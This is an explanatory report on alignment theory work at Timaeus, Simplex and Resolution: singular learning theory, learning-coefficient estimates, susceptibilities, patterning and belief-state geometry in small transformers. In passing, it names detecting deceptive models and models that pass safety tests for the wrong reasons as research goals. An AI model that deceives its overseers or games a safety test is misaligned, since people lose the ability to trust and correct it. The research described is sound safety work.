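The founders think theory is especially valuable when machines do much of the work, because someone must separate real results from those that only look good. They write that "A proof is worth a thousand experiments" and that even a rough proof is worth hundreds. These figures are rhetorical and the founders offer no measurements, but the argument is reasonable. Theory predicts an outcome and an experiment tests the prediction, so a false claim has to pass both checks. If a proof check and an experiment each let through one false claim in five, and their errors are unrelated, only one false claim in 25 will pass both.

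Some errors would pass both proof and experiment because they come from the definitions. A proof can show that an "honest" answer wins a debate, but if its definition of honesty misses something people care about, the proof will still be correct, and an experiment that uses the same definition will agree with it. The founders accept part of this objection. They say that their theories and proofs will be toy versions of reality, and that even a formal proof will never remove the need for experiments. Their argument therefore supports using theory and experiment together more strongly than it supports preferring theory.

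### The opposite conclusion from short timelines

Others have used the same forecast to argue against this kind of research. They say that if superintelligence is a few years away, theory may be too slow, and the time would be better spent on policy or on quick tests of existing models. MIRI's leaders chose policy. Hoogland told Hsu that MIRI's leaders had not concluded that alignment was impossible. As he understands it, they believe that a textbook from a hundred years in the future could explain how to do it, and he tends to agree. He and MIRI's leaders disagree about whether researchers can work out enough of the theory in time.

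Hoogland's favourite historical comparison is the steam engine, which people improved for years by tinkering before the theory of thermodynamics showed engineers how to go further. He expects AI to develop in the same way, with theory becoming more useful as trial and error becomes more expensive. In his example, though, the theory came after working engines. If the same happens with AI, a safety theory may come after the systems it was supposed to make safe.

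Short timelines also put pressure on theorists. Timaeus responded by adding projects with results due in months. Resolution's founders worry that their staff will be drawn into urgent work on current systems, as they believe has happened inside AI companies. They hope a culture of many separate research bets will prevent this.

Neither side thinks its own plan is likely to work. MIRI's chief executive had little hope even for policy, and Resolution's founders say much the same about their theories. The main change between MIRI's decision in 2024 and Resolution's launch was that by 2026 coding agents had made it more plausible that a small number of theorists could do the work of many. Readers who doubt that automation will help with the difficult parts of theory have good reason to prefer MIRI's conclusion. The two plans are compatible, since a delay in AI development would give theorists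 more time. Hoogland said he would love more time, but was unsure about a pause and worried that badly designed laws could do more harm than good.

### The worry about speeding up AI

Research that explains how AI systems learn may also help companies build more powerful ones. Van Wingerden and colleagues raised this problem themselves in 2023, accepting that progress in singular learning theory or developmental interpretability could speed up AI, as could bringing more scientists into the field. They were taking advice from other alignment researchers, and promised to have "institutional forms" for managing the risk by the end of their current research sprint. They also argued that scientists would turn to alignment anyway as the dangers became more visible, so outreach would mainly affect when they started and what they worked on. This is a reasonable defence of outreach, but it does not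 address the risk from the theory itself. Timaeus did not return to the subject in its early 2025 progress report.

Hoogland answered more directly in 2026, when he told Hsu that, on the margin, a better understanding of AI systems advances safety faster than capabilities because it gives people more control over them. Hsu had pointed out that a company with no interest in safety would also want a better theory. Hoogland offered no measurements to support his claim, and it is hard to see how anyone could measure it in advance.

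The best-known precedent, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), is discouraging. RLHF trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Hoogland said it came out of the AI safety community and was one of the main breakthroughs that turned text predictors into useful chatbots. Many people in the community now regret it because they think it did more for capabilities than for safety. Irving played an important early part in developing RLHF at OpenAI and DeepMind, and Resolution's founders cite this as one of his scientific credentials.

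Hoogland has also suggested, more hopefully, that companies may find they cannot keep improving AI without understanding it, in which case the knowledge needed for safety would come as a by-product. However, this would make the original worry more serious, because a nonprofit that publishes good theory may be giving companies the theory they need to make further progress.

Simplex and Transluce have said less about the risk. Neither Simplex's 2024 funding proposal nor Transluce's founding letter discusses it, and Transluce promised to release its tools openly. Astera, Simplex's host, also favours openness but says it assesses possible harms before it publishes results or releases code. Resolution's founders intend to publish quickly and openly, "subject to dual-use review", a check for results that could do harm as well as good. They have not explained who will do the review or what would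 lead them to withhold a result.

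## Timaeus: experiments on how structure forms in training

From its launch in 2023 until it merged into Resolution in 2026, Timaeus worked mainly on the idea that training data determine the shape of a network's loss, the measure of error that training reduces. In this account, the shape of the loss guides the learning process, which determines the algorithms the network ends up with and so how it behaves in new situations. Timaeus called this chain the S4 correspondence, after the four kinds of structure in it. If the chain holds, researchers could learn about a model's algorithms by measuring the loss around its parameters, and could change the algorithms by changing the data. Timaeus and its collaborators tested the links in experiments, mostly on models thousands of times smaller than commercial chatbots.

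### Flat directions and effective complexity

Suppose a network's predictions depend on two parameters, u and v, only through their sum. If the best value of the sum is zero, the loss near the best setting is (u + v)². Raising u by 0.1 and lowering v by 0.1 leaves every prediction unchanged. The data constrain only one combination of the two parameters, which leaves a flat direction along which they can change without affecting the loss. Deep networks have many flat directions, so the number of parameters is a poor guide to how complicated a trained network is.

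Singular learning theory (SLT) replaces the parameter count with a number called the learning coefficient, written λ. The local learning coefficient (LLC) is its value around one particular trained network. It depends on the volume of nearby parameter settings whose loss is within a small tolerance ε of the best. As ε shrinks, this volume shrinks roughly in proportion to ε^λ. A larger λ means the volume shrinks faster, because the data constrain the parameters more tightly.

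A network with one parameter, w, shows how this works:

- If the loss is w², it stays below ε while w lies between −ε^(1/2) and ε^(1/2). The width of this range is 2ε^(1/2), so λ = 1/2.
- If the loss is w⁴, the width is 2ε^(1/4), so λ = 1/4.
- If the loss does not depend on w at all, the width never changes, so λ = 0.

The range of w that keeps the loss within 0.0001 of its minimum is 0.02 wide for w² and 0.2 wide for w⁴. This width is proportional to the tolerance raised to the power λ. Multiplying the loss by a constant changes the width but not λ, so 5w² has the same λ as w², 1/2. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2024) therefore advises against thinking of λ as the breadth of a valley.

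When parameters affect the loss independently, their contributions to λ add up. A loss of w₁² + w₂⁴ + w₃⁴ has λ = 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/4 = 1, the same as a network with two fully constrained parameters and one that does nothing. If the data fully constrained all d parameters, λ would be d/2, the value classical statistics uses for every model. So 2λ is an effective parameter count. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) explains that specifying the network takes about λ more bits each time an already small error tolerance is halved.

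### The trade-off between accuracy and complexity

Watanabe's theory describes Bayesian learning. A Bayesian learner does not pick one set of parameters. It spreads probability over all of them and moves the probability towards those that fit the data as more samples arrive. How much probability a solution and its neighbourhood receive depends on a quantity called free energy, F, and the solution with the lowest F receives the most. For a large number of samples n,

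F ≈ nL + λ log n

where L is the average loss per sample and log is the natural logarithm. Error costs nL, which grows in proportion to the data. Complexity costs λ log n, which grows much more slowly, so it matters most when data are scarce.

If solution A has a loss of 0.100 and λ = 20, and solution B has a loss of 0.101 and λ = 10, then A is slightly more accurate and B is simpler.

| Samples | Free energy of A | Free energy of B | Favoured solution |
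|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1,184 | 1,102 | B |
| 100,000 | 10,230 | 10,215 | B |
| 117,000 | 11,933 | 11,934 | Nearly equal |
| 1,000,000 | 100,276 | 101,138 | A |

B has the lower free energy until 10 log n equals 0.001n, at about 117,000 samples. The change is abrupt because a free energy gap of x means odds of e^x to one. At 100,000 samples the odds are more than 3 million to one in favour of B, and at 130,000 they are about 200,000 to one in favour of A. This is a phase transition in the SLT sense, in which the learner jumps from a simple, rough solution to a complex, accurate one without any sudden change in the data.

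If two solutions have the same loss, their relative odds depend only on λ. When their values of λ differ by 1, the simpler one, with the lower λ, is about n times as likely.

Developers instead train large networks with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which starts from one random setting of the weights and repeatedly adjusts them to reduce error on small batches of data. According to *Patterning* (Wang and Murfet, 2026), some theory and experiments suggest that SGD finds the solutions a Bayesian learner would favour, but this is still a hypothesis. Most of Timaeus' experiments use networks trained by SGD, so they also test this hypothesis. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026) asks working mathematicians which algorithm training will select from the many that fit the data.

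### Estimating λ by sampling

Nobody can calculate λ exactly for a realistic network. Lau and colleagues devised a way to estimate it, which they published two months before Timaeus launched:

1. Start at the trained parameters and record the loss.
2. Take a small step that combines a downhill push from a batch of data, a pull back towards the trained parameters, and random noise.
3. Repeat this hundreds or thousands of times, recording the loss at each step.
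4. Average the recorded losses, subtract the starting loss, and multiply the difference by n / log n.

If the loss is flat in many directions around the trained network, the noise rarely raises it and the estimate is low. Without the pull, the noise could move the sampler to a different solution. In the one-parameter examples, the noise raises a loss of w² by (1/2)(log n / n) on average and a loss of w⁴ by (1/4)(log n / n), so multiplying by n / log n gives the correct values, 1/2 and 1/4. For a network with a million training samples, n / log n is about 72,000, so an average rise in loss of 0.001 would give an estimate of about 72.

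Lau and colleagues checked the method on deep linear networks, in which every layer only multiplies and adds. The mathematician Aoyagi had recently worked out the true λ for these networks, and the estimates matched it in networks with up to 100 million parameters. They also matched when the researchers first had to find a solution by SGD. This is good evidence that the estimator works, but a deep linear network computes only a single matrix multiplication, so the result is weak evidence about how the estimator performs on language models.

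They also trained ResNet18, an image classifier, varying the learning rate, batch size and momentum one at a time. The training loss fell to zero in most runs and so could not be used to distinguish them, but the settings that gave higher accuracy on new images also gave a lower LLC. Nobody knows the true λ of ResNet18, so Lau and colleagues compared the estimates only with one another.

### Stages in the training of small transformers

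Hoogland and colleagues applied the estimator throughout training to see whether changes in λ coincided with changes in what a network can do. They trained a language model with about 3 million parameters on ordinary text, and a transformer with about 50,000 parameters on a number puzzle. They estimated λ at many saved copies of each model, smoothed the resulting curve and looked for plateaus, where λ briefly stops rising or falling. The plateaus divided each training run into five stages. Estimating λ for the language model took about 200 hours on one high-end graphics processor.

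They then searched for changes that coincided with the stages. In the language model they found these (a token is a word or part of a word):

| Training steps | What changed in the language model |
|---|---|
| 0–900 | Learned which token tends to follow which |
| 900–6,500 | Began to use the position of tokens, and learned common runs of three or four |
| 6,500–8,500 | Began to form heads that look back at the previous token; the LLC fell |
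| 8,500–17,000 | Formed induction heads and became better at using its context |
| After 17,000 | No significant change found |

Attention heads let a transformer use information from earlier tokens. Induction heads are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came after it, so if "the cat" has appeared once, the model will predict "cat" when "the" appears again. Other researchers had already studied induction heads in detail, so Hoogland and colleagues could check their stages against established measures.

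In the number puzzle, the model saw examples produced by a hidden linear rule and had to predict the next answer. It first learned to make the best guess it could without using the examples. Between steps 1,000 and 40,000, it learned to infer the rule from them. The LLC fell between steps 40,000 and 320,000. During this period, the model kept improving on typical inputs but got worse on inputs with unusually large numbers, and many weights in one of its last layers shrank to zero. A developer testing only typical inputs would have seen steady progress. Developmental interpretability is meant to catch this kind of hidden change, though this example is small.

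Retraining the models from different random starting points gave similar stages. Standard measures of the loss's curvature did not show the stage boundaries in the puzzle model. However, the researchers looked for changes that fitted the boundaries they had already drawn, which leaves some room for confirmation bias. They present the two models as case studies and have not shown that changes in λ cause changes in structure. The theory also has two gaps. Strictly, the LLC exists only where the loss is at a minimum, and a half-trained network is usually not at one. In Watanabe's account, phase transitions raise λ, so the stages in which it fell have no full explanation.

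### Single heads and competing solutions

The LLC of a whole network is one number, which cannot show where a change took place. In 2024 Wang and colleagues refined it by letting only one part of the network, such as a single attention head, vary during sampling, and by measuring the loss on one kind of text at a time. According to Timaeus, tracking these refined LLCs in a small transformer showed how heads that started out alike took on distinct roles, such as induction or matching brackets, and came to specialise in code or in natural language. The transformer, which is the language model from the stage study, has only 16 heads in two layers, and researchers already knew many of its mechanisms, so this was more a test of the tool than a discovery about language models.

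Carroll and colleagues used the number puzzle to study the trade-off between accuracy and complexity directly. A transformer can solve it by ridge regression, a general method that works for any linear rule. It can also memorise the rules in its training data and assume that each new puzzle uses one of them, which is more accurate on the training distribution and useless for a new rule. The researchers varied the number of rules:

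- With few rules, the models memorised.
- With many rules, they learned the general method.
- With an intermediate number, they learned the general method first and later abandoned it for memorisation.

The LLC of the memorising solution rose with the number of rules. The intermediate case resembles the worked example above, with the general method as the simple solution B and memorisation as the accurate but complex solution A. With too many rules, memorisation is too complex for the model to learn. SLT explains all three outcomes with one formula, but Carroll and colleagues applied it after observing the pattern, which is weaker evidence than a prediction made beforehand. The result also gives a reason to study the course of training, because a model can find a solution that generalises well and then lose it while its training loss keeps falling.

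### Susceptibilities

In April 2025 Baker and colleagues introduced a finer measurement of how each part of a network would respond if one token, in one particular context, became slightly more common in the training data. The measurement is analogous to magnetic susceptibility in physics, which describes how a material's magnetisation responds to a weak magnetic field.

Nobody has to retrain the network to find out. The researchers run the same noisy sampling as for the LLC and compute

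χ = −Cov(φ, ℓ − L)

for each attention head and each token. Here φ is the rise in loss that comes from moving that head's parameters alone, ℓ is the loss on the chosen token in its context, L is the average loss, and Cov is the covariance, which measures how far two quantities rise and fall together. The 3-million-parameter model has 16 heads, so every token in context gets a list of 16 numbers.

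Baker and colleagues then looked for the main patterns in these lists. One of the strongest patterns linked repeated sequences in the text to the heads of the induction circuit. Wang and Murfet add that the match is inexact, because the pattern in the data is a contrast between repeated sequences and word endings. Even so, the method connected a regularity in the data with a mechanism in the network, as Timaeus had set out to do.

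In *Towards Spectroscopy*, Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026) moved to Pythia-14M, an openly released language model with 14 million parameters. They computed susceptibilities for 780,000 tokens in context and grouped tokens with similar susceptibilities into 510 clusters. Asterisks that meant multiplication fell into different clusters from those that marked italics. The words "will", "must", "should" and "would" shared a cluster when they followed a subject. A language model labelled the clusters, and the researchers reviewed the labels. In a random sample of 30 clusters, most had a single theme that described more than 90% of their members.

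As a check, the researchers compared the clusters with the features that sparse autoencoders had found in Pythia-70M, and 259 of the 510 clusters had a match. They caution against reading too much into this figure, since a token can have several features but belongs to only one cluster. Still, agreement between two very different methods is a good sign that both detect something real. Nearly all the examples they give concern grammar, punctuation, code or mathematical notation. Detecting deception would require finding very different structures, and nobody yet knows whether these would form clusters.

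### Tracing and shaping behaviour through data

The same sampling can help trace a model's behaviour back to its training data. Researchers have long used influence functions to estimate how much one training example affects one prediction. The classical calculation needs a matrix of the loss's curvature that is enormous for large networks, and flat directions make the result unreliable. Kreer and colleagues proposed a Bayesian version that avoids the matrix by using covariances from the noisy samples. Timaeus' *Latest News* lists their paper under September 2025 and, under October, one by Lee and colleagues on how influence changes between stages of training.

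Wang and Murfet used susceptibilities in reverse, in a method they call patterning. Susceptibilities measure how a network would respond to a change in the data, so researchers can choose the response they want and solve for the change that would produce it. A small change dh in the data produces a change dμ = χ dh in the network's structure, where χ is the table of susceptibilities. The smallest change in the data that achieves a desired dμ is dh = χ†dμ, where χ† is a generalised inverse of χ.

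The researchers first tried the method on the induction circuit of the 3-million-parameter model. They used susceptibilities to pick out the tokens most closely tied to the circuit, then retrained the network with those tokens weighted at zero, one, two or four times the normal amount, training four models at each setting. Induction heads almost entirely failed to form at zero weight, and formed earlier at two and four times the normal weight. Models trained at normal weight usually had one induction head and sometimes two, while those at four times often had three. The more interesting result is that a measurement on a trained network identified the right tokens, since a network would be expected not to learn a pattern removed from its training.

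The other experiment is closer to the problem of alignment because it resembles the case of the two chatbots that pass the same safety test for different reasons. A transformer had to judge whether a string of brackets was correctly nested. Li and colleagues had designed training data on which two rules always give the same answer. The Nested rule checks that every bracket closes properly. The Equal-Count rule checks only that there are as many opening brackets as closing ones, so it accepts strings such as "))((". These strings never appear in training, and only by testing a network on them can researchers tell which rule it has learned.

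Wang and Murfet measured how each training example affected the λ of networks that used each rule. According to SLT, raising a solution's λ makes it less likely, so they looked for examples that would raise λ for one rule but not the other. They found two types and generated more of each. Both rules reject every added string, so the new examples did not directly indicate which rule to use. They trained 100 networks on each dataset and scored them on the excluded strings, where a Nested network scores near 1 and an Equal-Count network near 0.

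| Training data | Mean score of 100 networks |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.310 |
| With examples meant to make Nested more complex | 0.004 |
| With examples meant to make Equal-Count more complex | 0.497 |

In the middle row, every network learned Equal-Count, as the theory predicted. λ also changed as predicted, rising substantially for Nested networks and hardly at all for the others. In the last row, the networks moved in the intended direction, but not through the predicted mechanism. The added examples were supposed to raise λ for Equal-Count, but λ fell for both rules, and much further for Nested. Wang and Murfet suggest that the theory is accurate for very small changes in data and that theirs were too large.

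To choose the data, the researchers needed trained networks that already used each rule, and they knew in advance what the two rules were. A company that wants an honest model has no confirmed examples of honest and deceptive models to compare, and could not be sure that those were the only possibilities. The experiment does support the link between λ and the outcome of SGD. With the original data, most networks learned Equal-Count but some learned Nested. When the researchers added examples that both rules treat identically, no networks learned Nested.

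### The founders' objection

When the founders launched Timaeus, they wrote that phase transitions might be rare or a poor target for alignment. The experiments resolve some of this uncertainty.

Phase transitions do occur in at least one very small network. Chen and colleagues studied a toy autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and reconstructs it, and found that both Bayesian learning and SGD moved rapidly between different ways of encoding the data. The LLC changed suddenly during these moves. The case is weaker for transformers. In its first progress report, in February 2024, Timaeus described the stages that Hoogland and colleagues had found as consistent with phase transitions in the Bayesian sense, but not necessarily fast in training steps. Its staff had begun to call them "developmental stages" instead, a term that implies much less. In the number puzzle, the stage in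 which the model learned to use its examples lasted 39,000 steps, which is hard to describe as a jump.

It is still unclear how common the stages are. Timaeus expected enough of the important structure to form in stages to make the approach worthwhile, but not all structure. Its evidence came from small transformers trained on text, number puzzles and, in a later study, sorting lists. Hoogland and colleagues expected only large changes, such as the arrival of in-context learning, to appear as plateaus in a whole network's LLC.

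Nothing so far shows that the stages are a good target for alignment. The founders hoped to detect the moment when a dangerous ability or value appears, but the stages they have found concern word pairs, induction and arithmetic. In January 2026 Elliott and colleagues extended the work to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, and this is a more natural place to look for goals.

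The research came to depend less on phase transitions. Gordon and colleagues applied susceptibilities to a finished model, and Wang and Murfet changed the data once, before training began. Neither method requires a sudden change during training. Timaeus acknowledged in early 2025 that researchers can use SLT for interpretability without studying development. If transitions turned out to be rare, that would undermine Timaeus's original picture of training, but most of its later tools would still work. A large difference between SGD and Bayesian learning would be a bigger problem, because patterning relies on the two being close.

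### Model sizes

In early 2024 Timaeus aimed to analyse GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, by the end of the year. A year later it reported that its main measurement worked on models with billions of parameters. Running a measurement on a model is a much weaker achievement than explaining how the model works. Ji, Wang and Sun, who are outside Timaeus at the University of California, Los Angeles, make this point in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026). They note that researchers had applied these methods to Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and to a 9-billion-parameter reward model (a model that scores answers during training), but that nobody had an independently identified mechanism at that scale to compare the results with.

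| Model | Parameters | What the methods explained |
|---|---|---|
| Number-puzzle transformer | 50,000 | Stages of learning, including a hidden loss of robustness |
| Small language model | 3 million | Stages, roles of heads, and data that control the induction circuit |
| Pythia-14M | 14 million | 510 groups of tokens that the model treats alike |
| Deep linear networks | up to 100 million | Nothing about structure, but estimates of λ matched the true values |
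| Larger Pythia models | 31 million to 1.4 billion | The groups from Pythia-14M still held together |
| Pythia models and a reward model | up to 6.9 billion and 9 billion | No known mechanism to check against |

Gordon and colleagues found some evidence that susceptibilities still work at 1.4 billion parameters. They measured what share of each token group's links led outside the group, which is close to 1 for tokens chosen at random. The share stayed well below 1 in every larger model they tried, which would be unlikely if the sampler were returning noise. But when they searched the larger models afresh, they found only 241 to 358 groups, against 510 in the smallest model, although larger models ought to distinguish more patterns. The researchers suspect that sampling becomes harder and distances noisier as models grow, and say that nobody has yet shown that susceptibilities work on frontier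 models. Timaeus had planned to reach tens of billions of parameters in 2025, and perhaps hundreds, but the largest model in Ji and colleagues' review of earlier work has 9 billion.

Ji and colleagues also found that, at a billion parameters, the sampler's standard settings moved each weight by several times its own size and changed the model's predictions, so the samples no longer described the neighbourhood of the trained network. When they strengthened the pull toward the trained weights enough to keep the predictions the same, the estimate reflected only that pull and contained no information about the model. Timaeus had reassured readers that a few hundred samples usually gave consistent estimates, but consistent estimates can still be inaccurate, since a sampler that strays too far in the same way each time will also produce them.

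Their own test used Pythia-1B, whose developers released saved copies from 154 points in training. They first altered or removed parts of the network and watched its predictions to identify the circuit it uses to match brackets. The model predicts the correct closing bracket only about 60% of the time. They then measured the loss around each of the network's 144 components in every saved copy, using a new sampler that stays among weights that preserve the model's predictions.

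The two kinds of evidence partly agreed. When the curvature of the loss around a component changed between one saved copy of the model and the next, the component's effect on predictions tended to change too, with a median rank correlation of 0.51 (1 would be perfect agreement). Much of this correlation came from a trend across the whole model, so it is better evidence of when the model was changing than of which component was responsible. Curvature is also an older and simpler measure than λ. A count of tightly constrained directions, which is closer to what λ measures, was more specific to individual components. This count followed changes in their effects across the network as a whole, but not the growth of a component that had already joined the bracket circuit.

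## Simplex: experiments on what a network believes as it predicts

While Timaeus's researchers mostly measured a network first and interpreted the measurements afterwards, Simplex's researchers use theory to predict a network's internal structure before they look for it. The theory is computational mechanics, which Riechers described to Mahalingam as the study of which features of the past are useful for predicting the future.

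A system that predicts a sequence can treat two histories as the same if they lead to the same odds for everything that could follow, so it does not have to remember everything it has read. If the odds differ, even many symbols later, it has to keep the histories apart or it will eventually predict badly. When the sequence comes from a process with hidden states, the system needs a list of probabilities, one for each state the process might be in. Researchers call this list a belief state, a technical term that implies nothing about consciousness.

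### Updating a belief

Suppose a process has two hidden states, A and B. It emits "1" with probability 0.8 in state A and 0.2 in state B, and otherwise emits "0". After each symbol it stays in the same state with probability 0.9. An observer who knows all these numbers, but sees only the symbols, still has to work out which state the process is in. If the observer starts with a belief of 0.5 in A and sees a "1", the update has three steps:

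1. Multiply the belief in each state by the chance that the state would emit "1". This gives 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 for A and 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 for B.
2. Rescale the two numbers so that they add up to 1, which gives 0.8 and 0.2.
3. Allow for a change of state. The belief in A becomes 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74.

A second "1" raises the belief to about 0.84. Further 1s never raise it above about 0.87, because there is always a chance that the process has just switched. The order of the symbols also matters. The belief in A is 0.55 after "110" and 0.77 after "011", so an observer who only counted the 1s would predict less well than one who tracked the belief.

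For any number of hidden states, the rule is

η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾**1**)

where η is the old belief state and η′ the new one. T⁽ˣ⁾ is a table of the probabilities that the process, starting in one state, emits the symbol x and moves to another. **1** is a column of ones, so the denominator is the sum of the entries in the numerator.

With two states, a belief is a point on a line between 0 and 1. With three, it is a point in a triangle whose corners each represent certainty about one state. Each new symbol moves the point, and all the points it can reach form the belief-state geometry of the process. This geometry is often a fractal, because repeated updates map the triangle into smaller and smaller copies of itself.

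### The 2024 experiment

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, looked for this geometry in small transformers. Their main process, Mess3, has three hidden states and three symbols. Each state emits one particular symbol 85% of the time, and the process stays in the same state 90% of the time. They trained a four-layer transformer to predict the next symbol from up to ten earlier ones. Its residual stream, which each layer reads from and adds to, holds 64 numbers at each position. The network has about 140,000 parameters, calculated from its published dimensions.

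The transformer's training data contained only symbols, not the hidden states. After training, the researchers fed it every possible input and used the update rule to calculate the correct belief for each one. They fitted a linear map, b ≈ Wa + c, from the network's activity a to the belief b. The mapped points formed the predicted fractal, with a mean squared error of 0.0004, or a typical error of about 0.02 in position.

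A linear map from 64 numbers to a triangle has 195 adjustable values, so it might produce an attractive picture by chance. The researchers ran several controls:

- They repeated the analysis on copies of the network saved during training. The fractal emerged gradually, and the fit improved as the network's predictions did.
- They fitted the map on 20% of the inputs and tested it on the other 80%. The error hardly changed.
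- They shuffled the beliefs so that each input had the wrong one. The fitted points collapsed to the centre of the triangle.

They also used a process that emits two random bits and then a third, which is 0 if the two match and 1 if they differ. The first bit doesn't help predict the second, so a network trying to predict only the next symbol could discard it, but it is needed to predict the third. The transformer kept the distinction. Distances between its internal representations closely matched distances between the correct beliefs (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match) and matched distances between next-symbol predictions much less well (R² = 0.31). This result is a little less secure because the researchers found the geometry only by combining the activity of all the layers, which gives the linear map more numbers to work with, and because their main controls were for Mess3.

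The theory does not fully explain why the map should be linear. A theorem shows that an optimal recurrent network, which reads one symbol at a time, must retain all information relevant to predicting future symbols, but the equivalent claim for transformers is a hypothesis. Rick Goldstein, a participant in a hackathon that Simplex helped to run, built a transformer by hand that solved the random-bits task perfectly without a linear representation of beliefs, so training seems to favour linear solutions. The 2024 team acknowledged that they had not shown that the network used the belief states they found in it to make its predictions.

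### How attention approximates the update

Each belief depends on the one before, but a transformer processes all the earlier symbols in parallel, and a single attention head can only add up a separate contribution from each. In *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025) worked out the best a network could do under this restriction. Such a network starts from the belief it would hold with no evidence, then adds a correction for each earlier symbol, calculated as if that symbol were the only one it had seen.

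In the two-state example, a "1" raises the belief in A by 0.24, and 80% of that effect survives each further step. After two 1s, adding the effects gives 0.5 + 0.24 + 0.192 = 0.932, but the correct belief is 0.84. After three 1s the sum is 1.09, which is too large to be a probability. A later part of the network has to correct the sum.

The researchers found both stages in single-layer transformers trained on versions of Mess3. After the attention step, the activity formed a fractal that differed from the true belief geometry but closely matched the formula for separate corrections. The next component, which processes each position on its own, stretched this fractal into the correct shape.

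The formula also predicted that the attention a head gives to a symbol n steps back would shrink as (1 − 3x)ⁿ, where x is the probability of moving to each of the other two states. The trained networks followed this pattern. When x is above 1/3, the expression changes sign with every step, but attention weights cannot be negative. As the theory predicted, a single head failed in this case, while two heads, one adding and one subtracting, succeeded. The theory therefore explained part of the mechanism as well as the final shape, though the formula became less accurate when each symbol gave strong evidence about the hidden state. The study covered one family of processes and, as stated in the paper, none of the hierarchical structure of language.

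### Quantum and post-quantum beliefs

Repeatedly measuring a single qubit, the basic unit of quantum memory, can generate sequences that no process with a finite number of ordinary hidden states can produce. An observer's beliefs about a qubit lie in a ball instead of a triangle, so there are infinitely many possible states of certainty. For *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations* (2025), Riechers, Elliott and Shai trained transformers and LSTMs, an older, recurrent kind of network, on one such process, Bloch Walk. They found the predicted slice of the ball in the networks' activity. They also found the predicted geometry for the Moon process, which no finite quantum system can generate and which requires a more general "post-quantum" description.

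The networks ran on ordinary computers and had nothing quantum in them. Their activity is a list of continuous numbers, which can represent a point in a ball as easily as a point in a triangle. The correct geometry fitted the trained networks better than it fitted untrained ones, and better than an ordinary approximation based on only the last three symbols. The result suggests that networks find the most compact description of their data, even when no finite set of hidden states could provide it. Riechers and colleagues expect frontier models to use similar compression, but they tested only small networks. If they are right, researchers who look only for triangles in a language model will miss some of its beliefs.

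### Several hidden variables at once

In 2024 Shai and colleagues acknowledged that the full belief geometry of a board game or a natural language would need more dimensions than a network has. The number of combined states multiplies with each new variable. For N independent variables with three states each, a joint belief about all of them needs 3ᴺ − 1 dimensions, while separate beliefs about each need only 2N. A network with 10,000 dimensions could track eight such variables jointly or 5,000 separately.

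In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) tested whether transformers represent independent processes jointly or separately, in factored form. They ran five independent processes, three Mess3 and two Bloch Walks, and merged their outputs into single symbols from a vocabulary of 432. Nothing in the data showed that each symbol had five parts. A joint representation would vary in 242 dimensions and a factored one in 10. After training, 11 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's activity, against 135 expected for a joint representation. The main network was 120 dimensions wide, too narrow to hold the full joint representation, but a network with 480 dimensions gave similar results.

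Keeping separate beliefs loses no accuracy as long as each symbol can update every variable independently. The researchers broke this condition by replacing some symbols at random, which links the beliefs about the five processes. At every noise level, the networks still compressed their activity to about ten dimensions within a few hundred training steps. With little noise they stayed at that size and lost some accuracy, while with more noise they later expanded to use more dimensions. The researchers see this as a built-in preference for dividing the world into parts. The pattern also resembles the Timaeus result on a number puzzle, where some networks learned a simple general method before a more accurate and complex one.

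Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026), in *Beliefs in feedback*, carried out the causal test that the 2024 experiment lacked. None of them works at Simplex, though two had worked on the factored-representation study. They trained transformers on the behaviour of two simulated agents that respond to each other, and a linear map recovered the beliefs about both agents almost perfectly (R² of at least 0.992). They then replaced the part of the network's activity that held its belief about one agent with the belief a different sequence would have produced. The network's predictions moved about 98% of the way to those the altered belief implied. This is good evidence that the network uses the beliefs, but the intervention did not work on every process they tried.

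### From known processes to ordinary text

In all these experiments, the researchers knew the hidden process, so they could calculate the right answer and look for it in the network. Nobody can write down the process that generates English. Even for known processes, the calculation becomes impractical as the number of states and the length of the text grow.

Shai and his co-authors replied in 2024 that any set of sequences can be described as the output of a hidden-state process, if the process may have infinitely many states and change over time. Correctly nested brackets, for instance, correspond to an infinite chain of states. But Riechers and colleagues themselves point out that the theory is trivial without a limit on the number of states, because a process with infinitely many states can reproduce anything. Researchers therefore can't tell which shape to look for just from knowing that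 such a process exists for English.

Simplex's stronger reply, made by Shai and colleagues in the 2026 study, is that frontier models face "extreme pressure to factor" because they could not otherwise fit much of the world into a limited number of dimensions. This makes some kind of compression very likely, but the compressed parts may not be separate beliefs that a researcher could identify. Ehrlich and colleagues found that the separation can break down when the observed symbols record the agents' behaviour only coarsely. Text records only a small part of what its writers know and intend, so language may be closer to that case than to the clean experiments.

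Real models also predict imperfectly. In its 2024 proposal, Simplex cited a project from its hackathon in which networks too small to hold the full geometry learned a coarser version of it, as the theory predicts. It also planned to train transformers on selected Wikipedia articles and compare them with large language models, but two years later its main experiments still used synthetic data.

The closest result on a real language model is by Matthew Levinson, an independent researcher whom Simplex supported with a scholarship and computing. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (Levinson, 2026) groups sparse autoencoder features from Gemma-2-9B, an open Google model with about 9 billion parameters, and checks whether each group forms a triangle or a similar shape with more corners. Such a shape could appear by accident if each feature covered a different region, so Levinson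 tested whether a token's position within the shape predicted the next token better than any single feature did.

Five of the 13 candidate groups passed on at least one of two sets of samples. None of the three randomly assembled groups passed according to the figures in the results table, but one did according to its caption. Three controls are too few for a firm comparison, because all three would fail about 23% of the time even if random groups passed as often as the candidates.

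Only one group, which seemed to track whether a text was in the first, second or third person, also worked well when Levinson used it to steer the model. Its steering score was 0.419, compared with up to 0.358 for the random groups. One of its three corners had no clear meaning, and it failed the prediction test in the interior of the triangle, where the model would be uncertain and a true belief state should be most useful. Levinson calls the findings preliminary and says they do not confirm belief tracking.

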